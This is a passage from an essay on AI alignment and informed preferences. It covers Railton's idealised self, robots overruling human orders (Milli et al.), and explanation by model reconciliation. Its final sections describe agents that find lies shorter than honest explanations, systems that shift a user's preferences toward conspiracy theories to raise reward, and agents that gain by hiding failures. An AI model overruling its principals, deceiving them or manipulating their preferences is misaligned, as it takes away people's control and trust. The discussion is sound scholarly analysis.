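Railton defines what is good for a person, A, by imagining A+, a version of A with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing that A+ were about to take A's place. The definition uses what A+ would want for A, not what A+ would want for themselves, because the two have different needs. For example, A+ has no use for more information but may well want A to have some.

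Lonnie-Plus, an all-knowing version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and how unpleasant he will find clear fluids, and would still want him to drink them. For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him, rather than Lonnie-Plus's verdict, which those same facts explain. A robot could therefore work from the facts without simulating Lonnie-Plus.

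*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible goals for an AI system: to follow a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences revealed by their behaviour, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, or moral values. The first three favour milk for Lonnie, because he asks for it, means it, and would choose it from a menu. His informed preferences and his interests favour clear fluids.

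Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because they can rest on false beliefs, and also because people adapt their preferences to deprivation and may want little because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

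Gabriel points out that even informed preferences have a limit, because full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others. A well-informed arsonist could approve of a plan for a fire, and that approval would count as informed. All four criteria need separate limits on harm because they apply only to the person giving the approval.

### Which facts, in what order

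One objection is that there is no good reason to correct desires. The philosopher David Enoch argues that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, he argues, desires have nothing independent to be accurate about, so there is no similar reason to improve them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) answers Enoch's version of the objection.

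Sobel replies that information gives the person an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. The reply fits the box example well, because the person prefers a risk-free handover at A, which nobody can offer them.

Deciding which facts to include is harder, because a single true fact can mislead. Suppose the cup is full but the robot has a steady arm, so the risk of a spill at A is only 0.5% and A scores 9. The person wrongly thinks the cup is empty but still prefers the better option, A. If they learn only that the cup is full, and guess that the risk is 5%, they will switch to B, which scores 8. They return to A once they also learn about the arm. An agent that stopped after the first fact would therefore end up with approval for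 the worse option.

Requiring the person to know all the facts would prevent approval from resting on a false belief, but nobody can know much about what an all-knowing version of a person would want. A more practical standard is that the agent can stop informing the person when no other fact it knows would change their choice.

The order in which a person learns the facts may also matter. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in any order, but a person who hears about an electric shock first may hardly listen to what follows. Railton suggests breaking the large change from A to A+ into small ones, since people can often say how learning one fact would affect what someone wants. For example, Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do. Railton concedes that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, and calls that a big "if". If two orders lead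 to different choices, there is no single corrected person to consult. A cautious designer could accept only policies that the person would approve of after learning the facts in either order.

Correction might also change the values it was meant to reveal. Railton compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. A walker who studies photographs of the bank to learn that it is safe may develop a new dislike of heights. If that dislike lowers the shortcut's score by 8 points, the shortcut scores −12 and the detour is the better route after all. Railton replies that even asking people about their present preferences can change those preferences, so the problem calls for care but is no reason to give up on the idea.

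The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed self has any authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, she argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Rosati also worries about how much someone would have to change to become fully informed. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the related objection that a person may hold ideals about who to be that conflict with their current motives. He proposes counting those ideals among the motives.

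These objections are strongest when a correction would greatly change who the person is. Telling someone that a cup is full hardly changes them, and they can then confirm or reject the agent's guess about what they would prefer once they knew.

### Deferring to someone who is mistaken

Even when a person would not approve of a policy if they knew the facts, the agent may still lack permission to do the opposite. The guide robot may know that the shortcut is better, but it still has to decide whether to lead someone along it after they have refused to go.

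One argument for deferring to people is that they value autonomy, which Gabriel includes among the usual components of well-being. Suppose being overruled bothers the walker enough to subtract 7 points. The forced shortcut then scores −4 − 7 = −11, which is worse than the detour at −10. On this view, the robot should still overrule the walker whenever the gain is larger than the loss from being overruled. The shortcut gains 6 points over the detour, so here that loss would have to be less than 6.

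Another argument treats the decision as the person's to make, whatever the scores. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, compare AI agents with doctors and describe the British case of *Chester v Afshar*. A surgeon had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the court held him liable without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. The possibility that she would have agreed anyway did not excuse his failure to tell her. By the same reasoning, a robot that is sure Lonnie would choose water if he knew the facts should tell him those facts. If he still wants milk after that, the harm falls only on him, and the case for bringing it is much stronger.

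The agent may also be the one who is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this with a model in which a person and a robot share the same reward. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The person knows the weights θ that determine the reward but is noisily rational, so some orders are slips. The robot has to learn θ from the orders. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is

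$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\right]$$

Milli and colleagues simplify the problem by making each step independent of the others. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy is to act on the average of θ given all the orders so far. Δ is then never negative, because the robot could always choose to obey, so the best policy can't do worse than obeying. This robot follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when that order is best. A more error-prone person has more to gain in the long run, but the robot learns from them more slowly.

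All of this depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose someone orders the box at A nine times and at B once by mistake, always with an empty cup. A robot that has learned their preference uses A every time and gains 2 points by overruling the mistaken order. Now suppose the cup was full when they ordered B and the person could see it, but the robot's model doesn't include cups. The robot still overrules the order and loses 8 points.

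In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little when its model left out things the person cared about, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. They therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

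They also recommend a simpler way to learn, which is to adopt the weights that make the person's orders most probable. This robot follows the first order it receives if any weights could make that order the best one. It also behaves the same if it misjudges how often the person slips, which is not true of the theoretically best robot. Its willingness to follow first orders provides a way to detect a bad model:

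1. Obey every order for an initial period, such as ten rounds.
2. For each of those orders, work out whether a robot that had seen only that order would have followed it.
3. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something, so keep obeying.

In simulations with missing features, a robot that ran this check earned more than one that didn't.

The people in this model make random errors, not the systematic errors that a false belief causes. If a robot wrongly concludes from the walker's detours that they enjoy long walks, it will obey them on the bank, where they are mistaken, but may overrule them in town, where they correctly ask for the quickest street. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors are not just random, and conclude that robots should lean towards obedience for now.

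OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, includes guidance to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. An instruction is then evidence of what someone wants, and that evidence can be weaker when the person holds a false belief. Telling Lonnie about the dehydration would fit this approach, because he asks for milk to feel better. Under the Model Spec, models should also be honest, so hiding a failed installation would conflict with it even if the loss were tiny.

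### Correcting the belief

An agent that explains itself can replace a guess about informed approval with the person's own answer. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* turns this into a search problem. The agent has a plan π* that is best in its own model, and the person's model M_H makes some other plan look better. The agent looks for the smallest set of facts E that would make its plan look best:

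$$\min_{E} |E| \quad \text{such that } \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } M_H + E$$

Every fact in E has to be true according to the agent's model. The search starts from the person's model, changes one item at a time towards the agent's, and stops when the plan is optimal.

The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to carry a block to another place. Fetch topples over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso, and the tuck action does both. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person knows none of this and sees no reason to tuck. The table shows what they would expect after learning some of the facts.

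| What the person learns | Best plan in their updated model | How Fetch's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
| Moving requires both | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |

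The smallest explanation is one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. But the approval it produces is fragile, because if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think Fetch has forgotten to crouch. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* calls an explanation "monotonic" if no remaining difference between the models can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation requires the two facts in the last row. It meets the practical standard for informed approval, because nothing else the agent could reveal would change the person's mind.

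Several explanations can be equally small. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot can.

Another limit is that the correction applies only to the person's model of the robot, including what the robot is trying to do. If the box robot is rewarded for short arm movements, it can truthfully explain why it uses A, and the person will agree that A is best for that goal. But they may still want the box somewhere else. Their agreement about the plan amounts to informed approval only if they share the robot's goal.

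Explaining takes time, so an agent may prefer to do what people expect. *Expectation-Aware Planning* describes a planner that can combine the two. In its example, a rescue robot reports to a commander who has an old map of a damaged building. The commander thinks a blocked corridor is clear and an open one is closed by fire. The robot can take the open corridor and correct both beliefs. It can also clear the rubble from a third passage, which makes sense on either map but is not the best plan on either. If the robot corrected only the belief about the blocked corridor, the commander would think both corridors were closed and expect it to clear the rubble.

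The planner treats each explanation as an action with a cost and includes it in the plan, producing a "self-explaining plan". Ordinary actions can also inform people, as when a robot demonstrates a skill instead of describing it. The paper proves that finding a valid plan of this kind belongs to the same complexity class as ordinary planning. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* considers a robot that has gained new abilities. The robot could reveal them a few at a time and otherwise behave as before to avoid alarming its user.

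### Changing beliefs to win approval

Model reconciliation can easily be changed to drop the requirement that explanations be true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, who helped develop the method, point out that the same search can then find lies, and that a lie may be shorter than any honest explanation. In their example, rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a winding route, and a teammate asks why. An honest answer has to mention every pile of rubble, but the false statement that one door is blocked would explain the route just as well.

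The researchers asked 147 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge this lie about the route and other ways of misleading a teammate. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. On most questions, people either approved or disapproved, with few in between. Overall, they judged the robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so. About 60% of the third group approved of lying to a robot about the route. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval of the lie disappeared except where the teammate was a robot. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the drop suggests that many people doubted the deceived person would approve once they knew.

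Informed approval also has to cover what an agent says as well as what it does. The winding route is the best one, so a fully informed teammate would approve of it but might still object to the lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that lies can do cumulative harm, since placebos stop working once patients learn that doctors prescribe them.

An agent can learn to influence people without anyone designing it to lie. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with an MDP in which the person's reward function R_θ depends on their cognitive state θ. The agent's actions can change this state, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If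 the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them, exposing him gives a net gain from the third step onwards.

Present approval can't serve as a test here because the system produces it. Informed approval would help if there were a fact to appeal to. If the conspiracy theories are false, the informed Bob is the one who doesn't believe them. But Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, so someone has to judge which state should count rather than derive it from the mathematics alone.

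Even then, some problems remain. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep him writing even though it makes him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious approach accepts a policy only if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every cognitive state the person could be in scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

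$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, which is the only policy that passes in Bob's case.

In the box example, this test lets a false belief rule out the better option. Suppose that if the robot did nothing, the person would put the box at A themselves, with the same risk of a spill. Using B would actually be 8 points better, but the person, who thinks the cup is empty, scores it 2 points lower, so the robot may not use it. Ruling out B this way would make sense if the person's values differed between the two states, but it makes much less sense when the difference is whether they believe there is water in a cup, because they can look.

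In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose building influence openly into the agent's objective. Their agent estimates a person's hidden state, such as trust and expectations, and receives rewards for both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction. For example, it might slow down to win back a user's trust. They recognise that an agent able to influence people for the better can use the same means to influence them for the worse, which they call "influential inseparability". They argue that modelling the influence at least makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast the agent may change someone's trust, but they leave them to future work.

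Their evidence so far is a small study in which students were told to steer a robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it. But the observers were mostly forming accurate beliefs, so the study doesn't test whether an agent can raise satisfaction without misleading anyone.

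Whether an agent has a reason to correct a person's false belief depends largely on what the satisfaction reward measures. Tsoi and colleagues suggest rewarding high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprise, depending on the task. An agent rewarded for trust can gain by hiding its failures, and one rewarded for surprise can gain by keeping expectations low. An agent rewarded for accurate expectations has a reason to tell the person that the cup is full.
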